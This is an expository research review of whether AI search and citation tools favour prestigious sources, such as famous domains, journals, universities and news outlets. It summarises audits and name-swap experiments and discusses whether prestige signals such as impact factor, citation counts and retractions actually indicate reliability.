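*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) lists the 25 domains that four AI engines cited most. Government sites received 33.0 per cent of the citations to these domains, and Wikipedia received 15.2 per cent. This could reflect a preference for official and famous sources, or just the fact that large sites cover more subjects and so match more questions, even if a tool ignores which site a page comes from.

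A small case in *User First Intelligence* (2026) illustrates how much a page's subject can affect whether AI tools cite it. The case covers 17,206 AI answers that cited one provider's web pages about telephone area codes. Two national phone carriers with high link-authority scores appeared in only 9 and 240 of those answers. Neither had published a page for each code. The paper notes that this does not prove a matching page is necessary, because it looked only at answers that cited the provider, and the carriers may appear more often in other answers.

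Some measures of authority are circular. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of two million citations, found that "domain authority" was one of the two best predictors of how often AI tools cite a page. But the study calculated a domain's authority from how often the tools had cited that domain's pages. The result shows that some domains get many more citations than others, but not whether prestige, relevance or quality is the reason.

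A page's position in the search results could also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that when an AI tool and an ordinary search engine used the same domain, it was most often the engine's top result. If models favour whatever comes first in their input, link authority can influence citations even if no model responds to a site's name. Ease of reading may also play a part, since the pages that AI tools cited required about 14.6 years of schooling by a standard formula, compared with 18.2 for the pages from ordinary search. Some sites also block crawlers or are hard for software to read.

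Copied articles make it harder to measure whether tools favour high-status sites. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test of eight tools on extracts from news articles, found that some tools cited syndicated or copied versions instead of the originals. If a tool cites a large portal's copy of a small newspaper's story, an audit will count it as a citation of a popular source. Domain ranks also can't distinguish a genuine local newspaper from a partisan site that imitates one.

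Finally, popular pages may be more accurate, in which case a tool that favours them helps its users. The audits based on Tranco ranks didn't check whether the pages a tool passed over were more accurate than those it cited. Grossman and colleagues describe an AI Overview that declared Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. Of the several sources cited, only a satirical Facebook post contained that claim. Facebook is one of the most popular domains, so an audit by Tranco rank would count the post as a top-ranked source.

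### A comparison that could separate the causes

Researchers would first need to choose questions without regard to which sites get cited, as *User First Intelligence* proposes for its area codes. For each question, they would record every page the tool found, its position in the results and whether the tool opened it. Fact-checkers who could not see the sites' names would then mark which pages contained an answer and whether that answer was true.

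With these records, researchers could compare cited and uncited pages that contain an answer to the same question, and control for accuracy, position, length and ease of reading. If popular sites still had an advantage, that would be better evidence of a prestige heuristic than the existing audits provide. It would not be conclusive, since popular pages might be better in some unmeasured way.

An experiment can deal with unmeasured differences. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a model answers repeatedly from the same saved copies of retrieved pages while the researchers change how the documents are presented. The model's instructions do not reveal that documents are being compared. Researchers could test prestige the same way by shuffling the order of the pages, swapping the addresses of famous and unknown sites, and seeing whether citations followed the address or the text. Separate tests on questions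 where only the famous site was right and questions where only the unknown site was right would show when following the name helps and when it harms.

Tests on saved pages leave out the index and the retriever, where much of the selection may happen. Testing those stages would require running the same questions through a product's search system with its popularity signals and site restrictions on, then off. Only the companies that run ChatGPT and Gemini can do this for those products.

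## Do models favour famous journals and highly cited papers, and are these more reliable?

A scientific paper's marks of prestige are its journal, its authors' universities, and its citation count (the number of later works that list it as a reference). Language models that write references from memory strongly favour highly cited papers. There is much less evidence about tools that search the literature first. Neither a famous journal nor a high citation count is a dependable sign that a finding is true.

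### References written from memory

Much of this research builds on an experiment in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers masked the citations in 166 machine-learning papers, gave GPT-4 the abstract and introduction of each, and asked it to suggest a reference for every gap. About 64 per cent of the suggested references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The bias persisted when the team controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors. A follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), found the same preference across scientific fields in 274,951 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers.

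*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) extended the question to ten small and mid-sized models. The models wrote 69,557 references on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and Naser matched 40,529 of these to real papers. The median citation count of the matched papers ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, compared with field medians of between 50 and 100.

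That comparison probably overstates the bias. One set of prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, and the other asked for its most significant recent advances, so a human expert would have listed famous papers too. Algaba and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between the models' choices and those of people who had already filled the same gaps.

Even before a model judges quality, it remembers famous papers better than obscure ones. A widely cited paper's title and author names appear in thousands of reference lists, blog posts and course pages, so a model processes them many times in training. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 write 100 computer-science references. Seventeen of the papers did not exist. Niimi scored the rest by how closely they matched the true records, with 1 as a perfect match, and the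 score rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations. Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the records almost word for word.

Checking that references exist therefore also favours famous papers. If a model tries to cite 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, it might correctly recall 90 per cent of the famous ones and 30 per cent of the obscure ones. The check would then pass 45 famous and 15 obscure references, so three-quarters of the confirmed references would be famous even though the model tried to cite equal numbers of each. Naser found that 95.6 per cent of references given by three or more models were real, compared with only 16.5 per cent of those given by a single model. Keeping only the references that several models give, in order to screen out fabrications, would probably increase the share of famous papers further.

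The size of the bias also depends on why a model cites a paper. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacements. When the models cited work to support a claim, they chose papers cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as the ones people chose for that purpose. When they cited work to dispute or improve on it, the gap was much smaller, and Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose less-cited papers than people did. But only 11 to 17 per cent of the models' citations were critical, compared with 19 per cent of people's.

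In one example, the human authors had cited a 2024 study for the point that language models lack a working "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a 2023 paper titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, and wrote a sentence endorsing that paper.

### When the tool searches first

A search step largely solves the recall problem, because the tool can copy the details of a paper it has found. The bias can still enter when the model writes the search terms, when the search engine ranks the papers, which it may do partly by citations, and when the model decides which results to use.

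Liu and colleagues repeated part of their test on 599 of the gaps, this time giving GPT-5.1 live web search. About 10 per cent of the model's citations were still critical, compared with 33 per cent of the human citations in the same sample. The team measured only the tone of these citations, so we don't know whether search led the model to choose less famous papers.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested only how models choose which papers to cite from a set they are given. They collected 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, each with 50 to 500 citations. They hid the journals and citation counts, invented the authors' names and shuffled the years. Eleven models then received random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten from each. The tenth of the papers that the models cited most received 23 to 30 per cent of all their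 citations, compared with 15.6 per cent if the models had picked at random. The models also largely agreed on which papers to favour. When eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, their combined choices were close to random, though one expert did most of those tasks.

The models could not have responded to journal names or displayed citation counts. They tended to favour papers on core methods over applied work, and GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed when the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts. The models may have learned in training what highly cited papers tend to be about, or they may share criteria for what makes a paper worth citing. Alemohammad and colleagues leave this open. Either way, hiding prestige signals from a generator would not make it spread its citations evenly.

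Tests of deep-research tools have mostly measured how much they find. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven such tools found 21 per cent of the papers that experts had cited, and the best of three newer ones found 25 per cent. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a narrower test, in which the leading tool missed about half of the experts' list of older papers with measurements of a heart-muscle protein. These results don't show whether the missing papers were less cited than the ones found.

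Searching by following citations could favour famous papers. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that starts from a few search results and follows the citation links between papers. It found about ten times as large a share of the relevant literature as a plain keyword search did. But a paper with 1,000 citations can be found through any of 1,000 reference lists, so it has many more chances to enter the results than a paper with five citations, unless a later step corrects for this.

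### Changing the author's university

Models that grade papers can also respond to where the author works. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. The model received each article many times with the same text but a different invented author. Each author worked at Harvard, Stanford, or one of two less prestigious public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. The team also varied the authors' names to signal gender and ethnicity, and paired every name with every university so that it could estimate the university's effect separately.

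A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0 per cent and the reviewer's by 0.6 per cent. Either reduction is less than one point for a paper that would otherwise score 85 out of 100. The editor's penalty appeared in all three fields, at 0.5 per cent in the physical sciences, 1.1 per cent in the biological sciences and 1.7 per cent in the social sciences. It remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests.

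The effect on recommendations was less certain. The reviewer's rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, which was only just statistically significant. The editor's rate of rejecting papers without review did not clearly change.

The bias was consistent but small, and was found in one model released in 2024. It might matter more for borderline papers, since a selective journal had already accepted all ten articles. Howell and colleagues also describe two other audits that found models favouring elite institutions, one on more than 1,000 economics papers and one that tested nine models on machine-learning papers. These findings fit the preference for prestigious publishers that Schuster and colleagues found using invented facts. Since the same text received two different average scores, at least one must misjudge the paper's quality, but we cannot tell which from the experiment.

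### Is research in famous journals more reliable?

These preferences could improve answers if famous journals published more reliable research. Researchers usually rank journals by impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year. Björn Brembs reviewed the evidence in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (2018) and concluded that the quality of methods does not rise with journal rank, and may fall in several fields. In neuroscience, studies in higher-ranked journals had no better statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. In crystallography, the most prestigious journals published models of molecular structure that were of below-average quality.

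A preference for surprising results could explain part of this pattern. Suppose experiments detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time and report an effect in 5 per cent of cases where none exists. If half of the ideas tested are true, 94 per cent of the positive results are correct. If the ideas are more surprising and only a tenth are true, 64 per cent are correct. A journal that prefers surprising results can therefore publish more false ones even if every experiment is equally careful.

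Other studies are more favourable to famous journals. Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts checked the statistics in 281 psychology articles for *The (Mis)reporting of Statistical Results in Psychology Journals* (2011) and found that errors were more common in low-impact journals. Ludo Waltman and Vincent Traag argued in 2020 that a journal's rank can be informative about a single article, and under some assumptions more informative than the article's own citation count. Their argument depends on how well editors and reviewers judge papers.

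In *Citation Counts and Journal Impact Factors Do Not Capture Some Indicators of Research Quality in the Behavioural and Brain Sciences* (2022), Michael Dougherty and Zachary Horne used a much larger sample of 45,144 articles and 190 attempts to repeat published experiments. Citation counts and impact factors predicted accurate statistics, strong evidence and successful replication only weakly and inconsistently, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

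Replication rates don't show whether famous journals are more reliable either. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* (2018), Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated 13 of 21 experiments (62 per cent) from two of the most famous journals. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration successfully replicated only 36 per cent of the studies it repeated from three psychology journals. But the two projects differed in their subjects, sample sizes and ways of choosing studies, so the gap may have little to do with the journals.

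In psychology and neuroscience, then, a tool would gain little by trusting a paper more because its journal has a higher impact factor. This evidence comes from established journals, so it doesn't mean that a tool should treat them the same as outlets that publish anything for a fee.

### Why retraction counts are ambiguous

A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. *Retracted Science and the Retraction Index* (Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, 2011) compared 17 journals and found that those with higher impact factors retracted a larger share of their articles. This may not mean that their articles are less reliable, because a retraction happens only if someone notices a fault and the authors or the journal act on it, and famous papers get more scrutiny.

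If 20 of every 1,000 papers in a famous journal have serious flaws and readers catch half of them, the journal has ten retractions per 1,000 papers. If 40 of every 1,000 papers in an obscure journal have serious flaws but readers catch only a tenth of them, that journal has four. The famous journal's retraction rate is then two and a half times as high, even though its papers are half as likely to be seriously flawed.

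In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, based on hospital records that the company Surgisphere said it held. Outside researchers questioned the data within days, and three of the study's authors retracted it less than two weeks after publication. The case is evidence against *The Lancet*'s checks before publication, but the same paper might not have been retracted if it had appeared in a little-read journal. Brembs relied on measures of method partly because retractions can depend on how widely a journal is read.

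### What a citation count measures

A citation count measures how often later papers cite a work, whether or not they agree with it. Of the works cited in the papers that Liu and colleagues studied, 21 per cent were cited to support a claim, 19 per cent as a contrast and 60 per cent as background. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* adds that reference lists also credit software and acknowledge foundational papers. All of these citations count equally, so a study that 50 papers criticise gains 50 citations.

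A failed replication also does little to reduce a paper's later citations. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers from three large replication projects in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021). The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and the gap did not change after the failures were published. Only 12 per cent of the later citations of failed findings acknowledged the failure. Paul von Hippel followed 98 psychology articles in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) and estimated that a failed replication reduced later citations by 5 to 9 per cent compared with a successful one, though the true effect could have been zero.

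Even retracted papers continue to be cited. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports on a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. Of these, 53 per cent had been cited a year or more after retraction. Most of the cited papers received few such citations, but one received 637 of the 2,210 in total. Some of the citing authors may have been discussing the retraction, though the study could not reliably check this.

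### Retracted papers in AI answers

Models often learn a retracted claim without learning of its retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79 per cent of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82 to 88 per cent of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted.

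*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes an earlier test of GPT-4o-mini, the model that marked papers down for coming from a less prestigious university. In that test, the model wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

Search helps only if the tool checks whether a paper has been retracted. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools noted a retraction. Consensus has since started to use retraction data. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* that no free AI tool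 could reliably detect or exclude retracted studies.

Fame may sometimes make a paper's retraction easier for AI tools to detect. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay asked eight tools about a paper whose retraction had been widely publicised. The tools retrieved and summarised the paper, but several of them, including Ai2 ScholarQA, flagged the retraction. A search can find news stories and blog posts about a publicised retraction, whereas the only record of a less publicised one may be a notice on the publisher's site.

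### Choosing between a famous paper and its correction

A tool that finds both a famous paper and a later correction should give almost no weight to the difference in their citation counts. For example, a 2014 experiment might have 2,000 citations, while a larger 2024 study that failed to repeat it has 30. Ranking by citations would put the 2014 paper far ahead, but if 1,900 of its citations come from papers published before 2024, those citations are not evidence against the larger study.

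The tool would do better to compare the studies themselves by checking whether they tested the same claim, how many people or samples each included, and how well each ruled out other explanations. The later study isn't automatically right, since a small replication can miss a real effect and a critic can make mistakes. If the evidence doesn't settle the dispute, the answer should give both results.

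Retractions are easier to handle, because the tool can look them up. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, which had flagged 392 of them as retracted. Replications and critiques seldom come with such a label. To find them, a tool would need to search the papers that cite the famous one, including those with few citations, for any that retested its claim.

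## Does a source's name change a model's choice when the content stays the same?

Yes, when researchers swap the names on two passages and leave the text alone, language models change some of their choices, usually in favour of the more official or better-known name. This holds for both invented and real sources, and for models released from 2023 to 2026. But most of the experiments use questions with no correct answer, so they measure source preference, not lost accuracy.

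Early work examined the text of sources but not their names. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) compared paragraphs that models found convincing with those they did not. Readability and vocabulary range made no difference. For every model except GPT-4, how closely a paragraph matched the question in meaning strongly predicted whether the model found it convincing. This suggests that models could favor a page for its relevance, regardless of who wrote it.

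### Invented people and invented sources

Schuster and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of a source's name separately from anything a model had learned about real people or publishers. They used tables describing 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and companies, and changed one detail at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. One table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and another as 14 August 1987, with every other row the same. Using plain tables also ruled out differences in writing style.

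The sources were fictional too. Newspaper names used common American patterns, such as an invented place name followed by "Herald". Government agencies included the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights. Social media users had names like @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals had ordinary first and last names. The model received both tables and a multiple-choice question, and had to answer A or B.

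The researchers did not count written answers. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, first without source labels and then with them. Their source preference metric is the difference:

SP = P(A | labelled) − P(A | unlabelled)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a label, because it slightly favours whichever table comes first. With the Civil Registry's name on that table and a social media user's name on the other, the probability rises to 0.70. SP is then 0.15, or 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the unlabelled figure removes the model's bias towards the first table, along with any bias towards the date it rates as more plausible. The team also ran every pair in both orders.

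The researchers tested 13 open models, which anyone can download: four sizes of Qwen2.5 (7 to 72 billion parameters), three of OLMo-2 (7 to 32 billion), three of Llama 3 (3 to 70 billion) and three of Gemma-3 (4 to 27 billion). All 13 favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Between named sources, the overall order was government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer letters to numbers.

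Every model also tended to favour more popular sources, choosing newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To test whether the models simply favoured larger numbers, the researchers presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

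In another version, models could answer "Can't be answered". This was the sensible response because the tables don't establish when Sarah Kim was born, but most models gave it little probability. OLMo-2 7B gave it 0.2 per cent with or without labels. Adding labels lowered its probability from 59 to 46 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B and raised it from 46 to 56 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B. The order of preference among sources hardly changed when models had this option, so that order does not depend on forcing a choice.

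### Repetition can beat an official name

A claim from a social media user can overcome a government agency's claim if it appears twice. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against the social media claim in three arrangements, and measured how far each one moved the source preference:

| How the social media claim appears | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 |
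| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 |

When the table appeared twice, all the models switched to the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models stayed with the government source. They responded far more to the number of copies than to the number of people behind them. This is a mistake, because only independent agreement between two people provides some extra evidence.

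This weakness matters for RAG because a retriever can easily return several copies of one press release or news agency story. In the toaster hoax, repetition and prestige would both have favoured the false claim. However, the tables in the experiment were identical, so the effect may be smaller when each site rewrites the story.

Instructing the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original order of preference. The researchers therefore tried training Gemma-3 4B. They kept one copy of the model fixed as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to match the teacher's answer probabilities. The teacher always received each conflicting table once, while the student sometimes received one of them twice. Matching the teacher on inputs with repetition made up 80 per cent of the training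 objective, and matching on inputs without repetition made up the other 20 per cent. A further 200 training steps used only inputs without repetition, to help preserve the original preferences.

The training examples named only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. With an added instruction to consider credibility, repeating the social media claim shifted the trained model's preference by 7.2 points, compared with 33.2 points before training. When a government table conflicted with an unlabelled one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, but the preference for the government table also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

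This is a good result for a small model on artificial data, and the training carried over to kinds of source absent from the student's training data. But the method stabilises a model's existing preferences without improving them. A model that wrongly favours government agencies will continue to do so. The student could also learn to ignore real agreement among several sources. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would be enough in their simple setting, but that real systems can't do this without considering who the sources are.

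Before training, Gemma-3 4B favoured the government over social media users by only 3.4 points. Printing the rival claim twice had about ten times as much effect as the difference in source names.

### Real names on matched articles

With real sources, a model can also draw on what it learned in training about *The New York Times* or *Nature*. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested this with news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. They used two models from each of six companies:

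| Company | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B |
| Microsoft | Phi-4, Phi-4 Mini |
| Mistral | Mistral Nemo, Ministral 8B |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| DeepSeek | R1 Distill Llama 8B, R1 Distill Qwen 7B |

In the direct test, the model received the names of two outlets and ranked them, for example by journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it received two articles that said the same thing in different words, each under a different outlet's name, and chose one to publish. The researchers compared every pair of outlets and controlled for the order of the articles. An outlet's score is the share of comparisons it won. If only the text mattered, every outlet would score about 50 per cent.

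The scores varied widely, especially for the larger models. In the direct test, GPT-4.1 Mini's scores for American news outlets had a standard deviation of 29 points, about what a strict ranking from best to worst would produce. In the indirect test it was 18 points, so the names still had a large effect when the model had text to consider. The smallest Llama model's standard deviations were only 7 and 11 points. Models with strong preferences tended to favour the same sources.

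A model's answer about which source it trusts does not reliably predict what it will do. For some models and kinds of source, the ranking a model gave when asked directly differed considerably from the ranking inferred from its choices. Schuster and colleagues got a similar result when they asked their 13 models to compare sources without any tables. In 139 of 195 cases, the model stated the same preference its choices had shown, but more strongly. In 38 cases, it stated the opposite preference.

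The effect of a source's name depended heavily on the topic. In the indirect test, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 per cent of comparisons when its name was on health papers, but 19 per cent when it was on computer vision papers. Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97 per cent for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. A site-wide link score would not reflect these differences because it is the same for every subject. However, *PNAS* ranked highly across many fields, and *Symmetry*, a mathematics and physics journal, beat a leading machine translation workshop on papers about language technology.

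*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) attributed the same New Age statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible, with an average rating of 4.34, compared with 3.69 for the spiritual leader. Models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format, and rated both sources about equally in the other two. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics instead, the models' ratings of the spiritual leader fell sharply, although these statements were just as empty. The ratings depended on how well the speaker matched the wording, which is not evidence that a claim is true.

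Khan and colleagues also replaced source names with credentials alone. Models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited. Follower counts gave mixed results. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing articles. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the label gave its founding year or the number of years since then, although both give the same information. Designers who add credentials to source labels therefore cannot assume that a model will interpret them sensibly.

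Even the form of a source's name can affect a model's choice. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its ordinary name, but only 53 per cent under its handle on the social network X. A model that links names to sources this loosely may also favour sources that imitate trusted names.

### News stories under another outlet's name

Real news articles differ in content as well as source, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two. Khan and colleagues collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. Each model chose one of three articles to publish. The researchers hid the outlets' names in some runs, showed them in others, and swapped them between articles in others.

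Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the models' choices, and swapping the names changed them again. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when the articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. They chose right-leaning articles less often even with the names hidden, so content played some part, but the names widened the gap. The names affected smaller models less, as in the earlier tests.

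*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested citation, which is closer to what a RAG generator does. The study took 1,340 pairs of AllSides articles from 2024 and had each model answer a question from each pair with links to its sources. Its index is the number of citations to left-leaning articles minus the number to right-leaning ones, divided by the total. All five models showed a modest tilt towards left-leaning articles. The index was 5.0 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.8 for GPT-4o mini, 9.2 for GPT-4o and 10.6 for Qwen2.5 14B. An index of 10.6 means that left-leaning articles received about 55 of every 100 citations.

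Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the generator's tilt, and swapping them almost completely reversed it. The researchers also ran six retrieval methods on the same articles, and the methods' index stayed between −3.1 and 3.3 whether the names were present, missing or swapped. In this test, the names mainly affected the generator and had very little effect on the retriever.

GPT-4o identified an article's political side 64 per cent of the time from the text alone and almost 100 per cent from the outlet's name alone. The gap arose partly because the correct answers came from ratings of whole outlets. A neutral report from a left-leaning outlet therefore counted as left-leaning, which the model could not have known from the text.

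Neither news study separates political preference from prestige. The outlets that AllSides rates as left-leaning may also be more prestigious, and the models in Khan and colleagues' study chose articles broadly in line with their rankings of the outlets in earlier tests. An experiment could separate the two by comparing famous and obscure outlets on the same political side.

Both teams tried telling the models to avoid bias. In one prompt, Khan and colleagues told models to set aside preconceptions about news sources and consider only the article's quality. This made little difference, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Dai and colleagues used one prompt that asked for unbiased citations and another that asked the model to analyse each article's political bias first. These prompts increased the bias in nearly all cases. One possible reason is that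 a model asked to be unbiased chooses outlets with a reputation for being unbiased, though neither study tested this.

Models respond to instructions that give them something specific to look for. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano choose between Amazon sellers of the same product, it picked the cheapest seller 48 per cent of the time without guidance and 70 per cent of the time when told to put price first.

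Dai and colleagues advise against hiding source names, though it would be a simple remedy. Names help a model distinguish careful journalism from unreliable pages, so without them it might cite more misinformation.

### Newer models and real searches

The most recent of these experiments suggests that the preference has not faded. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents that ran their own web searches, using 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers that met certain requirements. The researchers first identified the sites each model favoured or avoided. They then paired results that met the same requirements, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the sites while keeping each title and description fixed.

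The table shows how much more often seven of the newer models chose an item under a favoured site's name than under an avoided one's, in percentage points:

| Model | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
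| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

A gap of 27 points means the favoured name won about 63.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. Every gap in the table is statistically significant except Gemini's for hotels. The other five models, which include older versions of Llama and Qwen, also had positive gaps in every category. Within the Llama and Qwen families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. None of the 12 models was a Claude model.

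Papers are the closest of the three categories to ordinary questions of fact, and the source's name affected choices less for papers than for products in every model. However, Song's team compared websites, so the result does not show how a model would choose between a famous journal and an obscure one on the same publisher's site.

The researchers also hid the sources' names and web addresses in full lists of search results, then restored the addresses first. This produced most of the total change, more than 80 per cent of it in nine of eleven models. Restoring the sites' names in the titles and text added little. Removing publishers' names from passages but keeping the links in the model's input would therefore leave most of the source preference in place.

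The models favoured particular sites, and prestige explains at most part of those preferences. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another very large American retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

### Where the preference may come from

A model might favour a source because its training text often mentioned that source alongside words of praise. Khan and colleagues tested one version of this idea by counting the documents in ten large collections of training text that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN appeared in few and ranked high. This is evidence against a simple effect of word counts, but what the documents say could still matter, because the counts did not separate documents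 that praise an outlet's standards from those that attack them.

Later training also affects which sources a model prefers. Llama 3.1 8B and one of the DeepSeek models started from the same base model, but after different further training, their source preferences differed markedly.

Song and colleagues showed that training can teach models to prefer an invented shop name. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products labelled with names such as Kelto and Varnis, always rewarding the choice of the product that better met the request. The models then chose between equally good products. They chose a shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time if its name had been on the better product in 80 per cent of the training pairs, 25 to 29 per cent of the time if it had been on the better product in 20 per cent, and about half the time if the split had been even.

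The reward depended only on the quality of the product, but the models still learned to use the name as a shortcut. Commercial models could acquire a prestige heuristic in the same way if famous sources are right more often than obscure ones in their training examples. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it explains any commercial model's preferences. The same method can also reduce a preference. The models chose Amazon over three rivals 54 to 63 per cent of the time before training on evenly split examples, and 50 to 52 per cent afterwards.

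Missing information seems to strengthen the effect. When a request specified a price and the product description gave none, some models' stated reason for choosing a favoured shop was that it usually has low prices. Adding the same suitable price to both descriptions reduced the favoured shop's share in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the shop's web address had no relation to the price changed almost nothing, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the favoured shop's share by 7 to 23 points. This fits the failure of the "do not be biased" instructions, since replacing an assumption about a source worked better than telling a model to drop it. But a designer would have to know which shop the model underrates, and the replacement claim might be false.

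### What a preference for names can cost

A model that chooses the Civil Registry's date of birth for Sarah Kim may be choosing sensibly, because a registry has better access to birth dates than a stranger on social media. The experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues also have no correct article to choose, so none of the three studies can provide a flip rate.

*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether authorship labels affect how well models cite their sources. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B received questions, each with a set of retrieved documents labelled as written by a human or a language model. Only one document in each set contained the answer, and the experiment checked whether the models cited it. The labels changed the quality of the citations by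 3 to 18 per cent.

All three models favoured documents labelled as human work, even when the researchers used the same human-written documents throughout and changed only the labels. On one set of questions, 57.4 per cent of Llama 3's citations were correct when the useful document had the human label and the others had the machine label. With the labels reversed, the figure fell to 45.7 per cent. For GPT-4, the figures were 69.1 and 65.8 per cent.

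The accuracy of the answers changed much less. Llama 3 answered 80.8 per cent of the questions correctly in the first arrangement and 78.4 per cent in the second, while GPT-4's score rose from 78.4 to 79.4 per cent. The labels had little chance to cause wrong answers because the researchers did not set a false answer under a trusted label against a true one. The clearer harm was to readers who followed the links, because more of them would reach a page without the answer.

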